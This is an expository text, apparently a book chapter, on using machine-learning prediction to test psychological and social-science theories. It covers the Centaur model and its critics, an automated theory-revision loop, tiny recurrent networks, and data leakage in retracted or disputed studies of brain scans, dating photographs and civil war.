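The score in the next table is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

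| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The last three experiments were not in the training data. Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than the specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment.

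The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur's input includes a person's earlier choices, so its predictions can adjust to someone who is unusually cautious or careless. Part of its advantage may therefore come from adapting to individual differences.

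### Four experts and two products

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to revise a theory about an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a network. Participants judged which of two products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product. When an expert approved only one of the two, that product was the better one 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert. *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of their article, gives the weights that three standard strategies put on the experts' approval.

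| Strategy | 90% expert | 80% expert | 70% expert | 60% expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted adding | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Take the best | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Under each strategy, people tend to choose the product with the higher total. In take the best, the first expert always outweighs the other three combined, because their weights add up to only 0.875.

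The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. One of its answers was a two-step strategy: people count the approvals and follow the best expert only if the count is tied. The researchers turned this strategy into equations and compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines the error with a penalty for each fitted parameter. Lower scores are better. The two-step strategy scored 181.7, which was better than the three standard ones but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

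They then inspected the ten choices where Centaur's predictions improved most on the two-step strategy. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer approvals but the support of a better expert. For example, the first and fourth experts approve product A, and the second, third and fourth approve product B. B has three approvals to A's two, so the two-step strategy predicts B, but the participant chose A. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict two-step order with a mixture, in which each expert's weight is

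*s* × (take-the-best weight) + (1 − *s*) × 1

where *s* lies between 0 and 1 and differs from person to person. In the example, A's total minus B's is 1.25*s* − 1, so people with *s* above 0.8 favour A. This version scored 71.7, about as good as Centaur, and anyone can read it.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb rather than follow a weighted-adding strategy. That conclusion goes too far, because the mixture is itself a weighted sum of the ratings. With *s* = 0.85, the weights are 1, 0.58, 0.36 and 0.26. A statistician who treated the experts as independent would weight each by the log odds that the expert is right, which gives 1, 0.63, 0.39 and 0.18 after scaling the first to 1. The two sets are so close that these data may not distinguish someone who mixes rules of thumb from someone who weighs the evidence almost ideally. The original weighted-adding strategy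 may have failed only because its weights were too even.

The revised strategy also lacks a held-out test. The analysis covered only participants excluded from Centaur's training data, probably no more than ten people. Binz and colleagues used the same choices both to find the flaw in the two-step strategy and to score the mixture. The AIC penalises extra parameters, but it does not correct for choosing the formula after looking at the errors. New participants rating new products would provide a simple test.

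### Removing the researcher from the loop

Researchers usually find the pattern in the disagreements by inspecting them. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B for this step. The model receives the code of the current theory and the choices that Centaur predicts clearly better than the theory does, and writes a revised theory as code. A program fits the new theory to each participant, compares it with Centaur again and returns the remaining failures to Qwen3-32B.

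They tested this on the same experiment with products and experts, running the process ten times from each of the three standard strategies. After five revisions, the theories had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best scored 71.73. Many of the theories gave extra weight to the best expert, much as the mixture does.

The result usefully shows that the loop works without a person, but the loop reached an answer that people had already found. Binz and colleagues cite work from 2018 on strategies between take the best and weighted adding, so the idea may have been in Qwen3's training data. The same risk applies when language models interpret text. The test again used the choices that had guided the revisions. An experiment on a topic with no published answer, scored on participants whose data the loop had not used, would be a much stronger test.

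### Whether Centaur uses the task

If Centaur predicts well for the wrong reasons, its disagreements with a theory could mislead researchers. Xie and Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025). They found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. When they removed the task entirely, Centaur still beat specialised models. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

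Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they deleted everything except the participant's choices, it still beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur mostly did not follow the order and again beat the cognitive models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions, though they acknowledge that its predictions were significantly worse in every altered condition.

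The false instruction is the least convincing of these tests. The rest of the text shows that the participant sometimes presses other keys, so anyone predicting that person's next choice should also ignore the instruction. The tests that delete information about the task are harder to dismiss, because if Centaur can predict choices better than a theory of the task without any of that information, part of its advantage has nothing to do with what the theory is meant to explain.

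In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran the broadest test so far. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the text removed, measuring how much of each model's improvement over guessing remained.

| Text given to the model | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
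| Minimal instructions, with outcomes and descriptions replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and choices only | −26% |

The models predicted almost as well without the instructions, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But without the details of what participants saw and won, they did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that past choices alone are not enough, and that Xie and Zhu's result holds for the sequential tasks they examined but not on average.

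A model with too little information should do no worse than guessing, so the scores below zero suggest that the altered texts were so unlike the training texts that the models made confident mistakes. Shuffling correlated features causes the same problem. The test shows that these models rely on the details of a task, but not how much past choices could predict by themselves. To find that out, researchers would have to train a model on texts that contain only past choices.

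Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments. But on 18 experiments outside Psych-101, only three of their fourteen models beat the best language model not trained on Psych-101. They therefore trust such models to show how much of people's behaviour is predictable, but only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. Wider datasets may extend that range, such as Psych-201, which is described in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) and has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

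### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

A model can predict each next choice well and still behave unlike people when it generates all the choices itself. Suppose one slot machine pays out often for 50 rounds and a second one does so for the next 50. A participant plays the first machine for 54 rounds, notices the change and plays the second for the remaining 46. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first round, but if it is used to generate the choices, it never switches machines.

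Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a game like this. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama. But when it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Llama behaved more like the learner that had produced the data. That learner was a standard mathematical model, so this result is only indirect evidence about human behaviour.

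In a second task, which used human data, people explore more with six choices left than with one, because they can use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this pattern, even though the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this task, 54.1 points compared with 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Both findings can be true, since two players can earn the same total while exploring at different times. In a third task, sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes, Centaur made many more errors than people.

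Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind. O'Grady (2025) reports in Science that critics found it can recall far more digits than a person can and respond with superhuman reaction times. The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack was more impressed. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, he called it the first model to do all these types of task just as a human subject would.

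Scientific regret minimization only needs good predictions of the next choice, so these failures matter less for it than for replacing participants with a simulation. But they still limit which hypotheses the method can suggest. If a theory's main error is that it fails to predict when people notice a change, a model that mostly predicts repetition will make nearly the same predictions as the theory in the rounds where people notice one.

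### Prediction without explanation

Bowers and colleagues' third objection is that even a perfect imitation might not explain anything. Knauff, Butz and colleagues (2026), in *When prediction replaces explanation*, call replacing explanation with prediction a threat to psychological science. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, develop the argument using tides. People used tables to predict high water long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity was responsible. The tables are still accurate, but nobody thinks they explain the tides. Van Rooij and Guest regard a network trained on human choices as a compressed table of the same kind.

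They also argue that a match between a model's internal workings and brain activity would not make the model an explanation. Parts of a digital clock correlate with parts of a mechanical one because both keep time, but the two work in entirely different ways. They add that a model of an experimental task would not be a theory of an ability such as reasoning, because the task captures only a small and artificial part of it.

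Their last argument, which applies directly to the automated loop, is that any fast automatic method can produce only "decoys", which look like theories but are not. They base this on proofs that generating theories of human abilities is intractable, meaning that no procedure can do it reliably in a feasible amount of time.

The tide argument succeeds against anyone who presents Centaur as a theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) attributes that ambition to Centaur's makers, but Binz and colleagues describe a predictive model as a first step and leave turning it into a theory for later. Oh and Gobet agree that such models explain nothing about how people arrive at a choice. The argument is much weaker against using a model to correct a theory. If a theorist believed that the moon alone causes the tides, a good tide table would show higher high tides than the theory predicted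 around new and full moon, when the sun and moon pull along the same line, and lower ones around the half moons. The table would show the theorist where to look, though it would not explain the errors.

Like the earlier result about turning networks into readable rules, the intractability argument excludes only a procedure that always succeeds. A procedure that sometimes suggests a good theory would still be useful if someone tests its suggestions. Van Rooij and Guest accept that the same limits apply to human scientists, who have to propose theories that are often wrong and examine them carefully.

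In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Yarkoni and Westfall argued that psychologists had focused so heavily on explanation that many of their intricate theories could hardly predict future behaviour. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the data that inspired it and still fail on the next sample, so they urged psychologists to test predictions on new data, as machine learning researchers do. They expected this to improve understanding eventually.

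Their argument is a good reason to reject theories that predict badly, but no reason to accept the best predictor as a theory. In the four-expert example, Centaur exposed an error that the two-step strategy's own fit would not have made obvious. But the two readable formulas, the mixture and the ideal weights, predict almost equally well, so accuracy cannot decide which describes what people are doing. To distinguish them, researchers could tell participants that the best expert is right only 75% of the time. People who weigh evidence ideally should then give that expert less weight, whereas people who mix fixed rules of thumb should treat that expert as before.

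### Networks small enough to read

Researchers can avoid choosing between a black box and a hand-made theory by using a tiny recurrent neural network. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar fitted networks with one to four units to the choices of individual people and animals in tasks where they learned from experience which option gives the most reward. A recurrent network carries a few numbers from one round to the next, so a network with one unit has to summarise all earlier rounds in a single number. The tiny networks often predicted choices better than classical cognitive models and about as well as much larger networks.

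A single number is easy to study, because a researcher can plot its value after each round against its value before. The plot for a classical learning rule shows what to look for. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Namazova and colleagues used for their simulated learner, a person's estimate *V* of what a slot machine pays changes after each reward *r*:

new *V* = *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.5, an estimate of 0.4 rises to 0.7 after a win and falls to 0.2 after a loss. The plot has two parallel straight lines with a slope of 0.5, one for wins and one for losses.

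If the line for wins is flatter than the line for losses, the person learns faster from wins. If a line bends, the learning rate depends on how good the person already thinks the machine is. A researcher can read either hypothesis from the plot without an importance score or a language model, and can write it as a small change to the equation.

The plot still describes the network, and two different habits can produce similar plots. Someone who learns quickly from wins and someone who tends to repeat any choice will both stay with a machine that has just paid out. A sequence with many losses tells them apart, because the one who repeats choices also stays after a loss. With four units, one plot can no longer show everything, so the researcher has to examine a few numbers at a time. A tiny network also works for only one kind of task, so it cannot replace Centaur for an experiment with few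 participants and no similar data.

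## Brain scans, dating photographs and civil wars: retracted, disputed and corrected results

Accurate prediction is the reason researchers study what a network relies on, whether the network has four units or 70 billion parameters. But a mistake in testing can make a model look accurate when it has learned nothing useful, and an accurate model may succeed for a different reason from the one its makers give. Mistakes in testing invalidated a study of brain scans and several papers on civil war. The model in a study of dating photographs predicted well on new photographs, but the reason is disputed.

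### Thirty-four people in a scanner

In 2017 Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and six co-authors reported that a computer could recognise young people with suicidal thoughts from their brain activity. Such a test would be valuable because people at risk often hide their intentions. The team showed 30 words, such as "death", "funeral" and "praise", to 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 17 without, while a functional MRI scanner tracked blood flow to different parts of their brains. A classifier used the scans to put 31 of the 34 people, or 91%, in the right group.

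The classifier used only six of the words ("death", "cruelty", "trouble", "carefree", "good" and "praise") and five brain regions. Since the six included ordinary positive and negative words, the team hypothesised that suicidal people also differ in what they consider good and important in life.

The team measured accuracy by leave-one-out cross-validation. They trained the classifier on 33 people, predicted the group of the remaining person, and repeated this for each of the 34 people. This is a fair test only if the left-out person has no influence on the classifier. Verstynen and Körding (2021), in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI*, objected that the team appeared to have chosen the words and regions by how well they separated all 34 people. If so, each left-out person had already helped to choose the features, which is a form of leakage.

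Verstynen and Körding reran the classifier on data that the team had posted, with and without the selection.

| Words | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 selected | 5 selected | 91% |
| 6 selected | all | 65% |
| all 30 | 5 selected | 59% |
| all 30 | all | 41% |

With 34 people, chance alone typically moves the accuracy about 9 points from 50%, so the score of 41% does not mean that the classifier had learned something backwards. Leave-one-out tests on pure noise also tend to come out slightly below 50%, because removing a person with a high reading lowers the average of that person's group, which makes the person look more like a member of the other group.

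Verstynen and Körding could not reproduce the selection, partly because the team had not shared all its code. Their own search, which also used everyone's data, chose one word and two regions and reached only 32% accuracy. So their reanalysis showed that the 91% depended on the chosen features, but not exactly how the team had found them.

According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), Verstynen wrote to Just's team in April 2020, and he and Körding submitted their criticism to the journal that summer. While revising its reply, the team itself confirmed that the method was flawed, and it retracted the article in April 2023. The team explained in the retraction notice that the features were "tuned to that particular dataset".

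### How noise becomes 92% accuracy

A simplified version of the study shows how much this kind of selection can achieve. With 30 words and about 25 regions, each person has about 750 measurements. In the simplified version, all of them are noise, and a coin toss decides whether each one is "high" or "low" for each person.

Some of the measurements will match the two groups by luck. The probability that one matches them for at least 25 of the 34 people, in either direction, is

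2 × P(at least 25 heads in 34 tosses) = 2 × 0.0045 = 0.009

Among 750 measurements, about seven will do this. The researcher keeps those seven and lets them vote on each person's group. Each is right for about 25 of 34 people, or 74%, and they are wrong about different people because they are unrelated. The probability that at least four of the seven are right about a given person is

Σ C(7, *k*) × 0.74*ᵏ* × 0.26⁷⁻*ᵏ* for *k* = 4 to 7 = 0.92

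Leave-one-out cross-validation would give the same figure. When one person is left out, each chosen measurement still matches the groups for at least 24 of the other 33 people, so its vote doesn't change. But on new people, the seven measurements would be right half the time.

Real brain measurements are correlated and are not simply high or low, so the example's 92% is close to the published 91% only by coincidence. But the example shows that a model can reach an accuracy this high without any signal.

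The remedy is to repeat the selection in every round, using only the 33 people in the training data. The left-out person's measurements are then fresh coin tosses, and the accuracy falls to 50%. In another critique of the brain-scan study, Dukart (2021) called for this kind of strict nested cross-validation, with as few human choices as possible, and for replication in held-out data. With this method, the selected words may differ between rounds. Seeing whether they do is useful to a researcher looking for hypotheses, because a list of words that changes whenever one person is left out is not worth interpreting.

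The team could also have shuffled the labels "suicidal" and "control" among the participants and repeated the whole analysis, including the feature selection. In the example, the shuffled labels would again give about 92%, exposing the fault. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the features would not reveal it.

Just and his co-authors had run two further tests that seemed to confirm their result. When they trained the classifier on about half of the participants and tested it on the rest, it was right 76% of the time. But they kept the words and brain regions they had chosen using data from all the participants. They also applied the classifier to 21 more people with suicidal thoughts, whose scans they had excluded as too noisy, and reported an accuracy of 87%. This test reused the original 17 controls. The classifier correctly labelled 17 of the 21 new participants, but it might have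 labelled almost any noisy scan as suicidal. Testing it on equally noisy scans from new controls would have shown whether it did.

### What a larger study found

*Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026), the new study promised in the retraction notice, compared 89 young adults who had suicidal thoughts with 65 who had no history of mental illness. Dolan (2026), in *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts*, reports that the accuracy was only 57–61%.

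Even this may overstate the result. Of the 154 participants, 89 were suicidal, so labelling everyone suicidal would be right 58% of the time. If the published 61% is the share of correct answers, the classifier is hardly better than that. If it is the average of the accuracy in the two groups, guessing would give 50%, and 61% would be a weak but probably real signal.

The hypothesis changed too. Only words related to suicide separated the groups, while positive and negative words did no better than chance. Five of the six words in the 2017 study were positive or negative, so only "death" remains. The activity that distinguished the groups was in brain regions associated with thinking about oneself, so Just and colleagues now propose that people with suicidal thoughts connect death with themselves.

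This hypothesis is narrower and easier to test, but the comparison with healthy people leaves depression as a confounder. Depression could make people think about themselves when they read "funeral", whether or not they are suicidal. Adding a group of depressed people without suicidal thoughts would separate the two explanations. The researchers also excluded 77 people whose minds had wandered during the scan, a third of those they started with, so the result may not apply to people who find it hard to concentrate.

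### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a model that predicted whether people were gay or straight from photographs of their faces. They used over 35,000 pictures of white Americans from dating profiles. A network built to recognise faces turned each picture into a list of numbers, and they used those numbers to predict the person's stated orientation. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating websites, not limited to one race or country.

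The table shows the chance of ranking a random gay person above a random straight one.

| Study | What the prediction used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski | five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Wang and Kosinski | outline of the face | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Wang and Kosinski | human judgement | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Leuner | one photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
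| Leuner | positions of facial features | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner | heavily blurred photograph | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Even with a score of 0.91, most of the men the model ranks highly could be straight, because few men are gay. Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, their reply to critics, give the example of 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, criticise such studies for stripping a social phenomenon of its context and for sorting everyone into two categories.

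There is also some dispute about the original sample. Wang and Kosinski removed users at random to balance the ages and sizes of their groups, which gave them some discretion over who stayed in, according to an analysis quoted in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. But Leuner's result does not depend on their sample, so there is still good evidence that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation.

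### From prediction to biology

The more serious dispute is about how to explain the results. The men the model rated most likely to be gay had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than other men, and the women it rated most likely to be lesbian had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than other women. Wang and Kosinski linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to unusual hormone levels in the womb. The same hormones affect how the face develops, so the theory predicts that gay men will have slightly more feminine faces and lesbians slightly more masculine ones. A passage quoted in The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* describes the results as "strong support" for the theory.

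Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, as summarised by Leuner, replied that people choose how to look in a dating photograph. In the average faces that Wang and Kosinski published, straight women seemed to wear more make-up than lesbians, straight men were more likely to have visible facial hair, and straight people of both sexes were less likely to wear glasses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also asked people about their grooming and habits. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's sexual orientation with a score of 0.70, almost the same as the network's 0.71 from one photograph.

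Camera angle could affect the score that Wang and Kosinski got from the outline of the face. They considered grooming an unlikely explanation for that score because people cannot easily change the shape of their jaw. But photographing a face from below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, all features that Wang and Kosinski describe as typically masculine. If straight men and lesbians tend to hold the camera lower, the outlines of their faces will look more masculine regardless of what happened in the womb. In the mug-shot study, by contrast, the jail took every picture from the same distance.

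Leuner tested several of these alternatives, and the most obvious cues do not explain the whole result. Head angle did not correlate with orientation, and the models could still predict orientation after Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair. The predictions also stayed the same when the same person posed with different make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle, though that test used only the critics' self-portraits.

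The results from blurred photographs are harder to reconcile with a theory about bones. Heavy blurring removes the shape of the jaw and nose and leaves mainly the colours and brightness of the face and the area just around it. A model trained on these pictures still achieved 72% of the full network's improvement over guessing for men and 81% for women. Make-up, lighting or the setting of the photograph could explain this. So could differences in how websites process images, if gay and straight people's pictures came from different sites. A high score is possible without shape, although shape may still matter, because a face can carry the same information in more than one way.

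Wang and Kosinski's network also did better on men than on women, while Leuner's did better on women. A biological difference in facial shape should be similar in both collections of photographs, whereas habits of presentation can vary between websites and countries. The reversal therefore hints that presentation played a part, but it is weak evidence because the collections differed in many other ways.

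### The authors' reply and a better test

Kosinski and Wang now write that the study was never about the origins of sexual orientation and that its agreement with the hormone theory "does not prove that theory". Instead, they treat the agreement as support for the classifier. This reverses the earlier argument but does not make it stronger. Differences in presentation would also make gay men look more feminine and lesbians more masculine in pictures, so the agreement cannot show that the classifier relies on anatomy.

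They give several other reasons to think it does. They started with a network trained to recognise the same person in different photographs, so passing details such as lighting should not affect it. Heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on the face and not the background. The classifier also worked about as well on Facebook pictures, and people judging the dating photographs did no better than people in earlier studies who judged standardised laboratory pictures.

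None of this rules out presentation as the explanation. Make-up, beards and glasses are all on the face, so a heatmap cannot separate them from anatomy, and many people wear them in every photograph. People choose their Facebook pictures, just as they choose their dating photographs. That human judges did poorly shows only that people find the cues hard to use. Kosinski and Wang themselves report that the average faces differed in eye make-up and necklines, and that straight men and lesbians more often wore baseball caps, which left a shadow on the forehead.

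Kosinski and Wang's warning about privacy does not depend on why the software works. If software can infer sexual orientation from grooming, it still exposes people who have not chosen to reveal their orientation. Kosinski and Wang count two successful replications, Leuner's and *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), whose title attributes the exposure to presentation.

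A better test would be to photograph gay and straight volunteers in a laboratory, with the same camera, distance, lighting and neutral expression, and without make-up, glasses or facial hair. The researchers would also collect a picture that each volunteer had posted online. If a model could predict orientation from the posted pictures but not from the laboratory ones, presentation would explain the result. If it did equally well on both, the signal would have to be in the face itself. Even then, weight, diet or skin care could be responsible, so supporting the hormone theory would require measuring hormones before birth.

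Wang and Kosinski could have tested the anatomical explanation by training a model on pictures with the anatomy removed, as Leuner later did by blurring them. If such a model does almost as well, researchers have no reason to prefer that explanation. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed any problem, because the accuracy was real. A model can learn real regularities that are specific to how people produced the data, as the networks did when they learned how often online participants guess about gambles.

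### Predicting civil war

Political scientists have traditionally used logistic regression to predict which countries are about to have a civil war. It adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Several papers reported that complex models such as random forests did far better. If that were true, those models would be a good source of hypotheses, because their advantage would have to come from thresholds or combinations of conditions that the regression misses.

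In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) checked the claim that complex models predict civil war better than simpler ones. They examined 12 papers on civil war and found errors in four, the same four that reported a clear advantage for complex models. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others reused the resulting data set. The fourth included features that were close substitutes for the outcome.

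After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the complex models were still more likely to rank a war above a non-war, but the difference in probability fell from 0.14 to 0.015. Reviewers could not have found any of the errors by reading the papers without the code and data.

### Why filling in gaps can favour a complex model

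An invented example shows how this kind of leakage can make a complex model look better than a simple one. A data set lists rainfall for each country and year, and rainfall has no connection with war. Half of the values are missing at random. The recorded values vary widely, but by chance they average 48 in years when a war began and 50 in other years. The researcher fills each gap with the average recorded value for the same outcome, so a missing value becomes 48 if a war began and 50 if none did.

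The filled-in values now reveal the outcome in both the training and test data. A decision tree can learn that a rainfall value of exactly 48 means war and exactly 50 means peace, while a logistic regression can learn only that less rain goes with slightly more risk. The table shows how often each model gives a random war year a higher risk than a random peaceful one.

| Which values the researcher filled in | Share of pairs | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
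|---|---|---|---|
| both | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| only the war year's | 25% | 0.5 | 1 |
| only the peaceful year's | 25% | 0.5 | 1 |
| neither | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.625 | 0.875 |

The regression does no better than guessing when one value is real and the other is filled in, because real values fall above and below the filled-in ones about equally often. The tree can make its predictions from the filled-in value alone, so it appears far better, although neither model has learned anything about war. A researcher who asked why the tree did better would find that it links a narrow band of rainfall around 48 to war, and might invent a theory to explain it.

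To prevent this, researchers should separate the test data before any processing, use only the training data to decide how to fill gaps, and never use the outcome to fill gaps in the test data. Shuffling the outcomes at the start and repeating every step would also expose the fault. The filled-in values would reveal the shuffled outcomes just as well, so the tree would still score 0.875.

Shuffling cannot detect a feature that stands in for the outcome, because shuffling breaks the link between the two. Someone who knows the data has to check whether a forecaster could have known each feature's value before the war began. For example, a count of soldiers killed in internal fighting would predict civil war very well but would not explain how it starts.

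### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews from other fields and found that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields, from medicine to computer security. They sorted the errors into eight types. The examples in the table come from this section, earlier sections or common practice.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | reporting accuracy on the training cases |
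| Processing training and test data together | filling in gaps in the civil war data |
| Selecting features on training and test data together | choosing six words using all 34 brain scans |
| Duplicates in both sets | the same headline in several Upworthy experiments |
| Features the model should not have | a medicine that patients take because they are ill |
| Training on data from after the test period | using the 1990s to predict wars in the 1980s |
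| Related cases in both sets | survey respondents from the same country |
| Test cases unlike those of interest | testing a diagnosis only on clear-cut patients |

An introductory course would cover some of these errors, but others are hard to avoid. Duplicates are easy to remove, but nobody has a general rule for how different two countries must be before data from one can fairly test a model trained on the other.

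The 294 papers do not show what share of research has leakage, because they come from fields where somebody had looked for errors, and a rate based on them would be too high. The total number of papers with leakage is probably much larger than 294, since nobody checks most papers for it. Verstynen told Retraction Watch that the brain-scan paper probably could not get published today, but that many studies from the same period are likely to have similar problems. Researchers have already taken hypotheses from those studies, and better standards since then do not correct them.

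### The REFORMS checklist

In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning. Its 32 questions are in eight groups, which cover study aims, reproducibility, data quality, data processing, modelling, leakage, performance measures, and how far the results apply.

To answer the questions on leakage, researchers have to show that every step of processing and modelling used only the training data, explain how they handled duplicates and related cases, and justify each feature. An honest answer on the first point would have exposed the selection of words in the brain-scan study. Just and his co-authors had described their stepwise search in the supplement, so they were not hiding it, but nothing had required them to state which participants it used.

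REFORMS helps less with the dating photographs, where researchers drew an unsound explanation from a sound test. Its questions about a study's limits could prompt researchers to ask whether a model would work on pictures that people had not chosen themselves, but they would still have to think of make-up and camera angles as possible explanations themselves.

A checklist also works only if researchers know what their own code does. The political scientists who reused the filled-in civil war data could have reported in good faith that they had kept training and test cases apart, because the leakage had happened before they received the data. Finding it required repeating the processing from the original data. In the brain-scan case, Verstynen could begin his reanalysis only because Just's team had posted code and some of its data after earlier criticism.
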